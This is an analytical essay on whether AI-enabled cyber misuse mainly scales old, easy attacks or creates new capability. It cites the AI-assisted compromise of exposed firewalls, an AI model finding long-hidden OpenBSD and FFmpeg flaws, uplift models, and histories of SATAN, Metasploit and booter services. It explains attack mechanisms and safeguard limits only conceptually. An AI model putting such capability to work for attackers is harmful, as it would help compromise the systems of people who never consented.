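# Whether AI adds to cyber misuse mostly by automating easy attacks or by creating new capability

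## The question and the terms it turns on

Cyber misuse of AI means using AI systems to break into computers, steal from them or disable them without the owner's permission. These are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can write working software on request. Criminals and state-backed groups both use them, but security researchers disagree about how much difference this has made. Some think AI chiefly makes old attacks quicker and cheaper. Others expect the serious harm to come from attacks that hardly anyone could carry out before.

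Someone with little skill can ask an AI assistant for a scanner, a program that probes many internet addresses to find which run a given service or have a given weakness, and have one within hours. Scanners are old, and this one will find only systems left poorly secured, but there are many of those. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, describes such a campaign. A Russian-speaking attacker of low to medium skill, probably one person or a small group, used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker got in through management pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step, and exploited no flaw in the firewalls themselves.

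In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A stranger could use the flaw to crash the machine over the network. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Testers had fed FFmpeg millions of random video files over the years without finding it.

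It matters a good deal which kind of attack AI adds more of, because an owner can fix a weak password today but cannot fix a flaw that nobody has found.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee an exploit. For example, Anthropic's researchers thought the FFmpeg bug would be hard to turn into a working attack.

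A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know of, or has not yet fixed, when an attacker uses it. Once it is public, usually with a patch, it becomes an n-day, and it remains one as long as some machines are unpatched. "Known weakness" is a broader term that covers published vulnerabilities, weak or reused passwords, and services exposed to the internet, so long as the owner could already have fixed them. The firewall attacker relied on known weaknesses.

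N-days are a little hard to classify. The flaw is already public, but someone still has to write the exploit, which can take real skill. They count here as known weaknesses because the owner had a fix available, though a very fast attacker may leave only hours to apply it.

Many attackers write no code of their own and rely on commodity tools, which are ready-made attack programs or services that a buyer can use without understanding them. The least skilled of these attackers are called script kiddies. Unlike a commodity tool, AI writes what the user asks for. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so it can also run a program, read the result and try something else. Model providers try to prevent misuse with safeguards such as refusals, monitoring, account bans and identity checks. These do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can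 download and run without the maker's supervision.

AI's uplift is the harm or success an attacker achieves with AI beyond what the same attacker would have achieved without it. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary by Jiwon Lim for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025. That figure doesn't measure uplift, because it would rise even if AI helped nobody, as long as more groups started using it.

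### The method claim and the people claim

The view that AI mostly automates easy attacks for unskilled people contains two claims. The method claim is that most of the harm AI adds comes through kinds of attack that were already possible. The people claim is that most of that harm comes from people who could not have carried out the attack before. Writers often treat the two as one, but either can be true without the other.

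A skilled group that automates its usual work fits the method claim but counts against the people claim. Lim's main example is a group of North Korean operatives who get remote jobs at Western technology firms under false identities. They use AI to make fake personas, mask their faces in video interviews and keep up with three or four jobs at once. The fraud is old, and the operatives were already good at it. CSIS accepts the method claim, describing AI's contribution so far as efficiency, but rejects the people claim. It says the groups that gain most are mid-tier ones that know enough to check a model's output but previously lacked the staff to work at scale. That ranking rests largely on a forecast by CrowdStrike, a vendor, of who is likely to benefit, rather than on measurement.

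The reverse case is a novice with a new flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. If criminals without training could do the same, the people claim might hold while the method claim failed. But these novices were professional engineers with access to a model that Anthropic had kept from the public, advantages a script kiddie would usually lack.

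Youth is also a poor guide to skill. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported on a teenage student near Tokyo whom police accuse of cancelling more than 46,000 subscriptions to an anime streaming service. Police say he found the vulnerability himself by studying the service's network traffic, and used ChatGPT to automate the attack.

The firewall attacker is harder to classify. Anyone can type a common password into one exposed login page, but AWS judged that a campaign of this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. This person could therefore have managed a single break-in without AI, but probably not the whole campaign. Much of the disagreement over who gains from AI depends on which of the two counts as "the attack". The campaign is the better unit because it produces the harm.

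People who track attackers still describe AI's effect quite differently. In November 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reported the view of Selena Larson, a researcher at the security firm Proofpoint, that relying on AI had led attackers into many mistakes, with little evidence of greater sophistication. Five days later, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) described widely available tools that help attackers breach corporate networks within hours. Both accounts may be right, because an attack can get faster without getting more sophisticated, which is all the method claim requires.

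### Most uses, most incidents or most damage

"Mostly" can refer to uses of AI, successful attacks, or financial and other damage. Researchers who read criminals' forum posts, as a Cambridge group has done, learn about uses, while companies that respond to break-ins count incidents. The claims that AI mostly automates easy attacks and that it mostly creates new capability are both about harm, so damage is the relevant measure. It is also the hardest to measure, because a few very large attacks can do more damage than thousands of small ones.

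A simple formula separates the things that AI might change:

harm = attackers × targets tried per attacker × success rate × loss per success

All the figures in this example are invented.

| Case | Attackers | Targets each | Success rate | Loss per success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled attackers, no AI | 10,000 | 20 | 2% | $5,000 | $20m |
| The same attackers with automation | 10,000 | 200 | 1% | $5,000 | $100m |
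| One skilled group with new flaws | 1 | 50 | 50% | $1m | $25m |

Suppose automation lets each unskilled attacker reach ten times as many targets. The success rate halves because the extra targets are less promising, but harm still rises by $80m. Suppose AI also helps additional skilled groups find new flaws. Three extra groups add $75m in harm, slightly less than automation does. A fourth brings their total to $100m, and the method claim fails.

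The answer is just as sensitive to the success rate. If automation lowered it to 0.5%, the unskilled attackers would cause $50m of harm, an increase of only $30m, and two extra skilled groups would be enough to outweigh that increase.

With four extra groups and the original success rate, automation adds 16,000 successful attacks and the skilled groups add 100. Over 99% of the new incidents are old-style attacks, but they account for only $80m of the $180m in added damage. Whether automation or new capability adds more to misuse therefore depends on whether misuse is measured by incidents or by damage.

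The people claim needs a separate calculation. All 10,000 unskilled attackers were active before AI arrived, so the extra $80m of harm they cause doesn't support it. With automation each attacker causes $10,000 of harm, and for a newcomer all of that is uplift. Leaving the skilled groups aside, AI would have to bring in more than 8,000 newcomers before they added more harm than the existing attackers.

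Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built much more detailed models from the same four factors. They split nine attack scenarios into steps, ranging from amateur phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to espionage by leading states. For each scenario, they estimated the harm first with negligible use of AI and then with attackers who had unrestricted access to a model of a given ability. They distinguished volume uplift (more attacks), efficacy uplift (a better chance of success) and target uplift (larger or better-defended victims).

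AI at the level of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No one factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more. These results count against treating the people claim as obvious. But the estimates are opinions, supplied by nine human experts for one scenario and by a language model playing the part of experts for the rest, and the team advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

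### Why attackers leave weak targets alone

The economics of crime offers an older argument for expecting the method claim to hold. Most internet users neglect basic precautions, and most of them get through each year unharmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, argues that this is because someone who attacks in bulk has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may get an attacker into the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than those accounts would yield.

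Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, wrote the condition for a profitable attack as E[G] − C > 0. E[G] is the average gain across failed and successful attacks, and C is the cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. An attack is scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, so that C(2N) is far below 2·C(N). Scalable attacks include bulk phishing, credential stuffing (using a program to try stolen username and password pairs on other sites) and scraping (automatically copying data from websites in bulk). Guessing a password from someone's favourite sports team is not scalable, because each victim takes new work. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that such work pays only against people of visibly high value.

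Choosing victims is a large part of the cost of an attack. Suppose one user in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. He then needs an observable trait that is about 500 times as common among profitable users as among everyone else. Such traits are rare, so he never targets most of the people he could profitably rob.

The same logic applies to the choice of vulnerability. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from evidence that bulk attackers on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. Writing an exploit costs a lot at the start and very little afterwards, so an attacker with one that works will put off writing the next. They derive the best time to bring in a new exploit:

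T* = (1/δ) · log[ C/r − (δ/(λ+δ)) · Δθ · N ]

C is now the cost of building the exploit and r the revenue from each machine. N is the number of machines, Δθ the extra share of them that the new exploit would open, λ the rate at which owners patch, and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer when the exploit is expensive or would open few additional machines. If the new exploit works only on machines that the old one already opens, Δθ is zero and the attacker has little reason to hurry.

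They checked this against more than two million records from the security company Symantec. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) cites a record of attacks worldwide in which researchers found fewer than twenty zero-days. But two of those were used in a combined two million attacks, so many attackers can use a new flaw once someone packages it. The Symantec data date from 2013 or earlier, and the model leaves out spies and others who pick a few valuable targets.

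Allodi and colleagues also consider another explanation, that attackers reuse exploits because only a handful of people can write them. They doubt it, since many sellers offer exploits on underground markets. Which explanation is right matters for AI. If skill is the bottleneck, a model that writes exploits removes it immediately. But if attackers reuse exploits to avoid work, they have little reason to use the model while their old exploits are still profitable.

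If AI lowers the cost per target, its most direct effect is to make neglected targets worth attacking. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes too many easy targets and too few attackers to use them. Cheap automation fills that gap with old methods, which favours the method claim.

Reducing the effort an attack takes also makes it possible to scale some attacks that couldn't be scaled before. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) predicted that attackers would tailor attacks to individual users, and that models would find thousands of easy bugs in products with only thousands of users each. Those bugs would be zero-days by definition, so the number of zero-days could rise steeply while the attacks stayed simple.

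The economic case for old methods depends on new exploits being expensive, and their cost can also fall. In the work-averse model, an attacker who can build exploits for nothing may use any vulnerability at any time. Anthropic's researchers ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times over OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. A working exploit costs more, but the cost of finding the flaws is small compared with what a ransomware gang can demand from one company.

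Turning access into money may prove harder to automate. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need people to receive the money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Herley thought that recruiting these people limited the trade in stolen bank passwords more than stealing the passwords did. A thief in that trade who breaks into ten times as many accounts may earn little more. Ransomware avoids the problem because the victim pays the attacker directly.

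## Vulnerability scanners and exploit toolkits: SATAN and Metasploit

Long before AI, security researchers argued over whether ready-made tools would let beginners carry out serious attacks. Two of those tools are good test cases because anyone could get them for free. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, which searches networks for known weaknesses, in April 1995. H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a collection of ready-to-run exploits, in October 2003.

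### What SATAN did

CIAC's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, explains how the scanner worked. The user opened SATAN in a web browser, typed in a machine or a whole network, and chose a light, normal or heavy scan. A light scan listed the machines that were running and some of the services they offered. A normal scan connected to common services, such as email and file transfer, and worked out the operating system and likely weaknesses from the replies. A heavy scan also looked for particular faults, such as a file server that let any visitor write to it.

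SATAN then listed the problems, with a short tutorial on each one and how to fix it. It did not break in.

A knowledgeable person could already do all this by hand. Farmer gave an example in the *Footnotes* to a survey he ran the following year: a person could connect to a machine's mail service, read the version number in its reply, and check whether anyone had published a warning about that version. Doing this for every service on every machine took knowledge and patience, and SATAN replaced both. The user still had to carry out the break-in, though for some faults that meant typing only two or three lines.

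SATAN mostly added convenience to an existing kind of program. Christopher Klaus had already written the Internet Security Scanner, but CIAC described its public version as limited and lacking a user interface.

### What people predicted, and what followed

According to O'Reilly's *Protecting Networks with SATAN* (1998), the Oakland Tribune compared SATAN's release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5000 addresses." CERT/CC (1995), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of break-ins, made a more careful prediction. It noted that the vulnerabilities SATAN looked for were not new, but that an easy tool for finding them raised the threat to sites that had not fixed them. It also warned that people might add code to SATAN for breaking in.

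Farmer and Venema gave defenders some time to prepare. Their release plan, reproduced in the mailing-list summary *Satan-where to find it*, offered the program to selected expert sites on 24 February 1995, major sites on 15 March and the public on 5 April. CERT/CC used its early copy to publish a list of the weaknesses SATAN looked for, with advice on fixing them.

CIAC wrote a detection program called Courtney. According to *courtney 1.2.README*, the program watched 30 services and raised an alarm when one machine connected to many of them in a short time. This worked against any scanner, not just SATAN, but Courtney could miss traffic on a busy network.

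Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995) joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the internet had survived the hordes, but two days was little time to judge by, and he had a rival scanner to promote. A year later, Dean (1996), a network support manager, wrote in *Satan?!* that "not much has come of this program".

The incident figures fit that impression but can't confirm it. CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* show 1,334 reported incidents in 1993, 2,341 in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995. Growth fell from 75% in 1994 to 3% in 1995, the year SATAN came out. CERT/CC had other explanations for the slowdown: newer response teams were taking some reports, sites were handling more incidents themselves, and its own staff had become better at recognising several reports as one incident.

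Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, reviewed CERT/CC's records for 1989 to 1995 and found 4,299 real incidents, with slightly fewer in 1995 than in 1994. Scanners appear in only 2.6% of the incidents, but the records mention any tool in just 18%, so the true share could be much higher.

There is some evidence on the other side. In July 1995, CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* reported a large increase in attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files between machines. Many succeeded, and programs that automated them had become widespread. The summary doesn't mention SATAN, but SATAN looked for NFS weaknesses, so attackers may have used it to pick targets. They needed some other program for the attack itself.

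A longer record comes from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which logged incoming connections from June 1994. *A Brief History of Scanning* (Allman, Paxson and Terrell, 2007) examined every thirtieth day up to the end of 2006. It counted an outside machine as a scanner if the machine had failed connections to at least four services and at least twice as many failures as successes. Scanning began to grow substantially only in 1998, three years after SATAN's release. Before October 1999, the laboratory recorded more than 30 scanning machines in a day only once.

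The big change came in 2001 with Code Red and Nimda, two worms, or programs that spread between machines by themselves. From then on, most connections to the laboratory were scans. The logs cover only one site, and the count misses scanners that made only one or two attempts there. Still, a tool that let beginners scan by hand left little trace in these logs, which filled with scans from programs that ran unattended.

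### Farmer's survey

In late 1996, Farmer used SATAN and some extra tests to check about 2,200 machines on the web without asking their owners (Farmer 1996, *Shall We Dust Moscow?*). He took the prominent ones mainly from the Yahoo directory and chose the others roughly at random, for comparison. He labelled a machine red if an intruder could get in almost at once through a known problem, and yellow if the danger was less immediate or if he could not confirm a probable red problem without a more intrusive test.

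| Type of site | Machines | Red | Yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 660 | 35.6% | 32.7% | 68.3% |
| Credit unions | 274 | 20.4% | 30.7% | 51.1% |
| US federal | 47 | 38.3% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Newspapers | 312 | 38.8% | 30.8% | 69.6% |
| Sex | 451 | 25.5% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
| All prominent sites | 1,734 | 31.1% | 33.9% | 64.9% |
| Random machines | 469 | 17.3% | 15.8% | 33.1% |

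In his *Conclusions and Recommendations*, Farmer called these figures upper limits. Garfinkel (1996) reported in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* that Venema thought they were probably conservative, because SATAN recognised only widely known problems. Both could be right. Some machines Farmer marked as vulnerable may have been safe, since he never tried to break in, and others that passed may have had flaws he didn't test for. Farmer thought prominent sites did worse partly because they ran more services.

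Farmer also estimated that a single new bug in wu-ftpd, a popular file-transfer program, would have exposed another 24% of the prominent machines, and one in the mail program sendmail another 9%. But known weaknesses already exposed up to 65%, so an attacker who would settle for any machine had little need for a new flaw.

Hardly anyone noticed the survey. According to his notes on *Testing methodology*, Farmer received three emails about it from the 2,200 or so sites, although Courtney and similar scan detectors were free. One administrator blocked him within ten minutes but later admitted that the scanned machine was probably vulnerable anyway, because it had a very old copy of sendmail.

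Twenty months after the release of a free tool that found these problems and explained how to fix them, many important sites still had them. Yet few criminals were making money from them. Farmer described intruders up to then as "generally benign" and pointed out that nobody could steal money by breaking into a bank's website, which was mostly an advertisement. In Herley's terms, SATAN had reduced the effort of an attack while the gain was still close to zero. Farmer expected that to change once money moved onto public networks. A thief who breaks into a company today can demand a ransom, which limits what we can infer about AI from the quiet years after SATAN.

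### Metasploit and the skill it replaced

Moore started Metasploit while working as a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their own systems. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) explains that his team relied on exploits from public and half-underground sources, most of them useless for professional work. An exploit often contained a fixed memory address that was right for only one version of the target. Its author seldom explained how to change the address, so a tester had to understand the flaw nearly as well as the author did.

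Metasploit put exploits into a common format. Users chose an exploit and, separately, a payload, which is the code that runs once the exploit succeeds. Metasploit therefore replaced the ability to adapt someone else's exploit to a new target, a much rarer skill than the one SATAN had replaced. But it didn't make its users experts. In Dark Reading's *HD Moore Unplugged*, Moore said that people who didn't know what an exploit was would find the version available then hard to use. He wanted a simpler one so that administrators could judge which patches mattered.

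Metasploit's first version had 11 exploits. Experienced exploit writers dismissed the second, released in April 2004, as a "crappy script kiddie tool", in the words of Metasploit's creator, H. D. Moore. They thought it was a wrapper around other people's code, though Moore and a colleague had rewritten every exploit in it. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009, and its *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012) announced the thousandth exploit that December.

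Rich (2013), in *Shattered Windows*, quotes HD Moore's Law, which the security researcher Josh Corman formulated in 2011: "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". Rich noted that Metasploit's community could add an exploit within hours of its becoming public. The rule sets a minimum standard for defence, since anyone can use what Metasploit contains, but it doesn't measure how many casual attackers do so.

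In 2007, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier's *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks in 4 Years* looked for signs of Metasploit in data from honeypots, decoy machines that record what attackers do to them. The researchers found a small, determined group that tried new exploits almost as soon as they came out and stopped after a day or two, rather than the script kiddies they had expected. That counts against the people claim for Metasploit, at least in its early years. But honeypots mainly catch people who attack machines indiscriminately, so they would miss someone who used Metasploit against one chosen company.

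### Does public exploit code lead to more attacks?

In July 2003 Microsoft patched a flaw in a Windows service that let machines run commands on one another. Working exploit code was public before the end of the month, and in August the Blaster worm used the flaw to spread across the internet. In the Berkeley logs, scans for that service were rare until that August, when they suddenly became heavy.

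But Blaster was unusual, because most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that only about 4% had one within a year of the vulnerability's publication. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020), which used more sources and no one-year limit, found public exploit code for about 13% of roughly 76,000 vulnerabilities published from 2009 to 2018. Between 5% and 6% of the 76,000 had been attacked, and only about half of those had public code.

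By those figures, about 130 of every 1,000 vulnerabilities would have public code and 55 would be attacked, half with public code and half without. Attackers would then use roughly 21% of the vulnerabilities with public code and 3% of the rest, a ratio of about seven to one.

Much of that gap may have causes other than publication. Researchers and criminals both target widely used software, so public exploits and attacks would go together even if no criminal ever downloaded a public exploit. Sometimes the attacks come first and a researcher then publishes code to study them. Security products also recognise attacks by known patterns, which are easier to write when the code is public, so attacks that use other code may go undetected.

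A later study by much the same group, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2021), dealt with part of the problem by estimating the odds of attack from several features at once, including which large company made the software. It covered about 25,000 vulnerabilities published between mid-2016 and mid-2018, of which 3.7% were attacked within a year. In the model, public demonstration code multiplied the odds of attack by about 4.5 (a log-odds increase of 1.5), and code in a ready-to-use toolkit such as Metasploit multiplied them by about 7.4 (an increase of 2.0).

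The maker's name is a crude stand-in for how many people use a product, and the model was built to predict attacks, not to find their causes. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that publishing code leads to some additional attacks and that packaging it in a toolkit probably leads to more, though how many more is unclear. Attackers can often manage without public code, since the other half of the attacked vulnerabilities had none.

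### The dispute over publishing

Publishing security tools gives defenders a way to test for weaknesses. Farmer and Venema made this argument in *What SATAN Is* (1995), where they called their program a "two-edged sword". They added that intruders, including beginners, already had more powerful tools. Farmer and Venema had such tools too, but they published SATAN, which found weaknesses, and withheld the programs that exploited them.

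Moore told The Decibel Podcast that software vendors wanted to set the rules for disclosure, including a ban on sharing exploits. He thought this left customers powerless, and that vendors would take security seriously only if he spread exploits as widely as possible. A vendor can't call a flaw theoretical when any customer can demonstrate it with a free tool.

Critics reply that attackers get the same tools for free, and that not every defender will act in time. CERT/CC's 1995 warning was about sites that had not fixed their problems. The argument that intruders already have better tools holds for skilled intruders, but the worry was always about people who did not have such tools or could not use them.

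CIAC thought any system's safety would depend on who ran SATAN against it first. Farmer's survey suggests that in 1996 many owners had not run it, or had not acted on the results. This weakens the claim that publishing a tool is enough to protect people, but it does not justify secrecy, since those machines would have been just as vulnerable without SATAN. The objection to publishing is stronger for exploits of recent flaws, because owners have had little time to patch and a toolkit saves an attacker real work.

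### How people limited the harm

Patching did more than anything else to make old published exploits less useful, once owners no longer had to remember to do it. Microsoft moved to a fixed monthly schedule for security patches in October 2003, and in August 2004 a major update to Windows XP pushed users to turn on automatic updates. Owners of servers and network equipment have been slower to adopt automatic updates because they fear that an update will break something.

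Researchers and vendors also settled on a compromise about timing called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details once a patch is out or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, allows 90. The deadline keeps some of the pressure on vendors that Moore wanted. Coordinated disclosure protects owners only if they install the patch before someone works out the flaw from it, which AI can now help to do.

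Governments meanwhile tried to control the tools by law. To avoid banning programs that defenders use, most made legality depend on intent.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty of 2001, is the model for many national laws. Article 6 asks countries to make it a crime to produce, sell, distribute or possess a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, if the person intends someone to use it that way. The drafters thought it would be too narrow to cover only programs made exclusively for crime. Article 6 excludes authorised testing. Countries may opt out of most of the article, but not of the ban on selling or distributing passwords. Prosecutors can bring cases only under the national laws that carry out the treaty.

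Britain's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, came into force in England and Wales in 2008. It covers anyone who makes or supplies a tool intending it for computer crime, and anyone who supplies one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. The second part worried security professionals, because the author of a popular testing tool can be fairly sure that some users are criminals. To address this, guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether the tool has a wide legitimate use and is sold through normal commercial channels.

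Prosecutors have rarely used section 3A, and they bring only a few dozen cases a year under the whole Act. They have mostly prosecuted people who sold to criminals, including operators of paid services that knock websites offline. In 2018 a court jailed Goncalo Esteves for two years. He had run a site where malware authors could check whether antivirus products would catch their programs, and had sold software for disguising malware.

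Germany's law went further, at least as written. Section 202c of its criminal code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or spreading a program whose purpose is to commit them. It contains no explicit exception for security testing. Some German researchers took their tools offline, and a security company's director, a university lecturer and a Linux user challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court.

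The court rejected the complaints in 2009, but its reasoning reassured the people who had brought them. The judges explained that section 202c covers only programs whose author made or altered them to commit a crime, and that this purpose must be outwardly visible. Ordinary dual-use tools therefore fall outside the law, and a tester who obtains real malware for authorised work is not preparing a crime. The editor of the computer magazine *iX* had already reported himself to the police for distributing a disc of security tools to readers, and prosecutors in Hanover declined to investigate.

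## Paid denial-of-service attacks: the booter services

A booter is a website that carries out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. These attacks send a site or a home connection so much traffic that it stops working, and they don't require a vulnerability in the target. The customer opens an account, pays, enters the target's internet address and picks a type and length of attack. This takes less work than Metasploit, whose users still had to choose an exploit and run it. After police closed several booters in May 2025, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that prices had started at 10 euros. Operators often call their sites stressers and present them as a way to test one's own servers, but customers mostly attack other people.

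Attackers had ready-made programs for flooding targets with traffic by the late 1990s, and protesters did it by getting many people to point their own computers at one website. Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020) describe in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* how splinter groups of the activist movement Anonymous later took up flooding for harassment, and how players of online games then wanted it to knock opponents offline during a match. Few of those players had the skill to do it themselves, so they paid others to do it.

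Most booters have relied on reflection. Their servers send small requests to badly configured machines, forging the victim's address as the sender, and those machines send much larger replies to the victim. Others use a botnet, a network of infected machines that obey one controller. Either way, the known weaknesses are in third parties' machines, so the victim has nothing to patch and needs a service that filters the traffic.

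### The work behind the website

Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters and read archived forum posts. They found that the largest booters rent dozens of servers. Somebody has to configure these, move them when a hosting company throws the booter out, and keep scanning the internet for machines that will reflect traffic. Customers need support too, because their payments fail or they don't understand the site. The work earns little respect among hackers, and few competent people will do it for long. One member of a cybercrime chat channel wrote, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it". (Mirai was a program that took over internet-connected devices, many of them through default passwords.)

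Many small booters avoid the worst of this by reselling the capacity of larger ones. One operator told the interviewers that 70% of his power came from other sites.

Researchers call this business model "cybercrime as a service". The history of Zeus, a program that stole online banking details, shows how it differs from selling tools. From 2007 criminals paid several thousand dollars for a copy, then had to write or buy a configuration file for each bank they wanted to target and find their own way of getting Zeus onto victims' computers. When the source code leaked, the market for copies collapsed, and sellers began charging a monthly fee to set up and maintain Zeus. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that such rentals reduced the skill needed to almost nothing.

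Booter customers seem to know very little. Police believe that most are minors. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) hosted the warning page that replaced a set of booters seized by police, and logged its visitors. Only about 2% of sessions came through a public proxy, which would have hidden the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Many customers wrongly thought that using a booter was legal.

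### How many attacks

Leaks and court cases have exposed some booters' own records. Titaniumstresser, run by a British teenager, reportedly launched 1.7 million attacks. He carried out 594 himself, about one in 2,900. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that vDOS, run by two men in Israel, earned more than $600,000 in two years. Its logs record 169,845 attacks in twelve weeks of 2016. Webstresser's logs record 412,059 attacks in about four months from October 2017, or some 3,100 a day. It had over 136,000 registered users when police closed it in April 2018, according to Kelly's *DDoS Marketplace Shut Down After Europol Operation*, though many may never have ordered an attack. Professional Security, a trade magazine, reported that by 2019 the largest booter was carrying out 30,000 to 50,000 attacks a day.

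Attacks across the whole market are much harder to count. Vu and colleagues compared four sources. Two were networks of honeypots that pose as machines able to reflect traffic, and they recorded 4.6 million and 9.8 million attacks in the two years to June 2023. NETSCOUT, a company that sells protection against flooding, logged 32.9 million attacks of all kinds. The running totals that booters display on their own websites came to about 55 million attacks a week in late 2022, over a thousand times the weekly count from the smaller honeypot network.

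Honeypots miss attacks that use other methods or other machines, and they count repeated orders against one victim as a single attack if the orders come close together. Booter operators want their services to look busy, so they have a reason to inflate the attack totals they report. An earlier statistical check found that most booters' totals didn't look invented, but the totals are still a better guide to whether attacks rose or fell than to how many there were.

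The typical attack lasts five to ten minutes and does little damage. Most victims of reflected attacks in the United States and Britain have been home users. Some attacks do more harm, such as those by pupils who disrupt online exams. The largest losses came from people with their own botnets. In October 2016 a Mirai botnet flooded Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and cut off Twitter, PayPal and Netflix for many users. A US court later ordered one of Mirai's authors to pay $8.6 million for attacks on a single university.

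Booters are therefore the clearest earlier case of harm caused only by making attacks easier. They offered no new kind of attack, and they let large numbers of people launch attacks they couldn't have carried out themselves, so both the method claim and the people claim hold for the harm that booters added. But that harm was spread over many small incidents, and a few skilled attackers may still have caused more total damage than all the booters' customers.

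### Court cases, seizures and adverts, 2016 to 2018

Police have acted against this market repeatedly, and the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group, has measured what happened each time. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used weekly counts of reflected attacks recorded by honeypots between June 2016 and April 2019. They fitted a statistical model with a rising trend and a seasonal pattern, since attacks increase in the school holidays. Wherever the real count fell well below the model, they estimated the size and length of the drop and looked for an event that might explain it. Five drops were statistically significant.

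| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| UK court sentences a teenager over vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences a Mirai author | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

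The researchers found the drops in attacks first and looked for explanations afterwards, which they acknowledge could lead to coincidental matches. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. The researchers think the Dutch increase was revenge, and it is hard to see another explanation for the pattern.

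Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks did not drop significantly after the operators of Titaniumstresser and LizardStresser were sentenced. They fell sharply after the Mirai sentence, but other events may have disrupted the market around then. Closing many outlets at once worked better. HackForums had been the place where customers found and compared booters, until its owner shut that section after a phone call with an FBI agent.

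The FBI's operation in December 2018 took seven booters offline and closed two of the three largest. One of them reopened under a similar name in March, and the booters' own attack totals began growing again. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the same operation by buying attacks on their own equipment and examining traffic at internet providers. They found a smaller fall in attacks, and one booter running under a new domain within three days. Some attackers probably also changed method, because reflected attacks stayed roughly flat from March while the booters' totals grew. Counting only reflected attacks would therefore make the operation look more successful than it was.

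The cheapest measure was an advertising campaign that cost a few thousand pounds. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when someone in the UK searched for booters. The adverts told young users that the attacks were illegal. Attacks had been rising in both Britain and the United States during 2017. While the adverts ran, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to about zero, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British attacks began growing again a few months after the adverts stopped.

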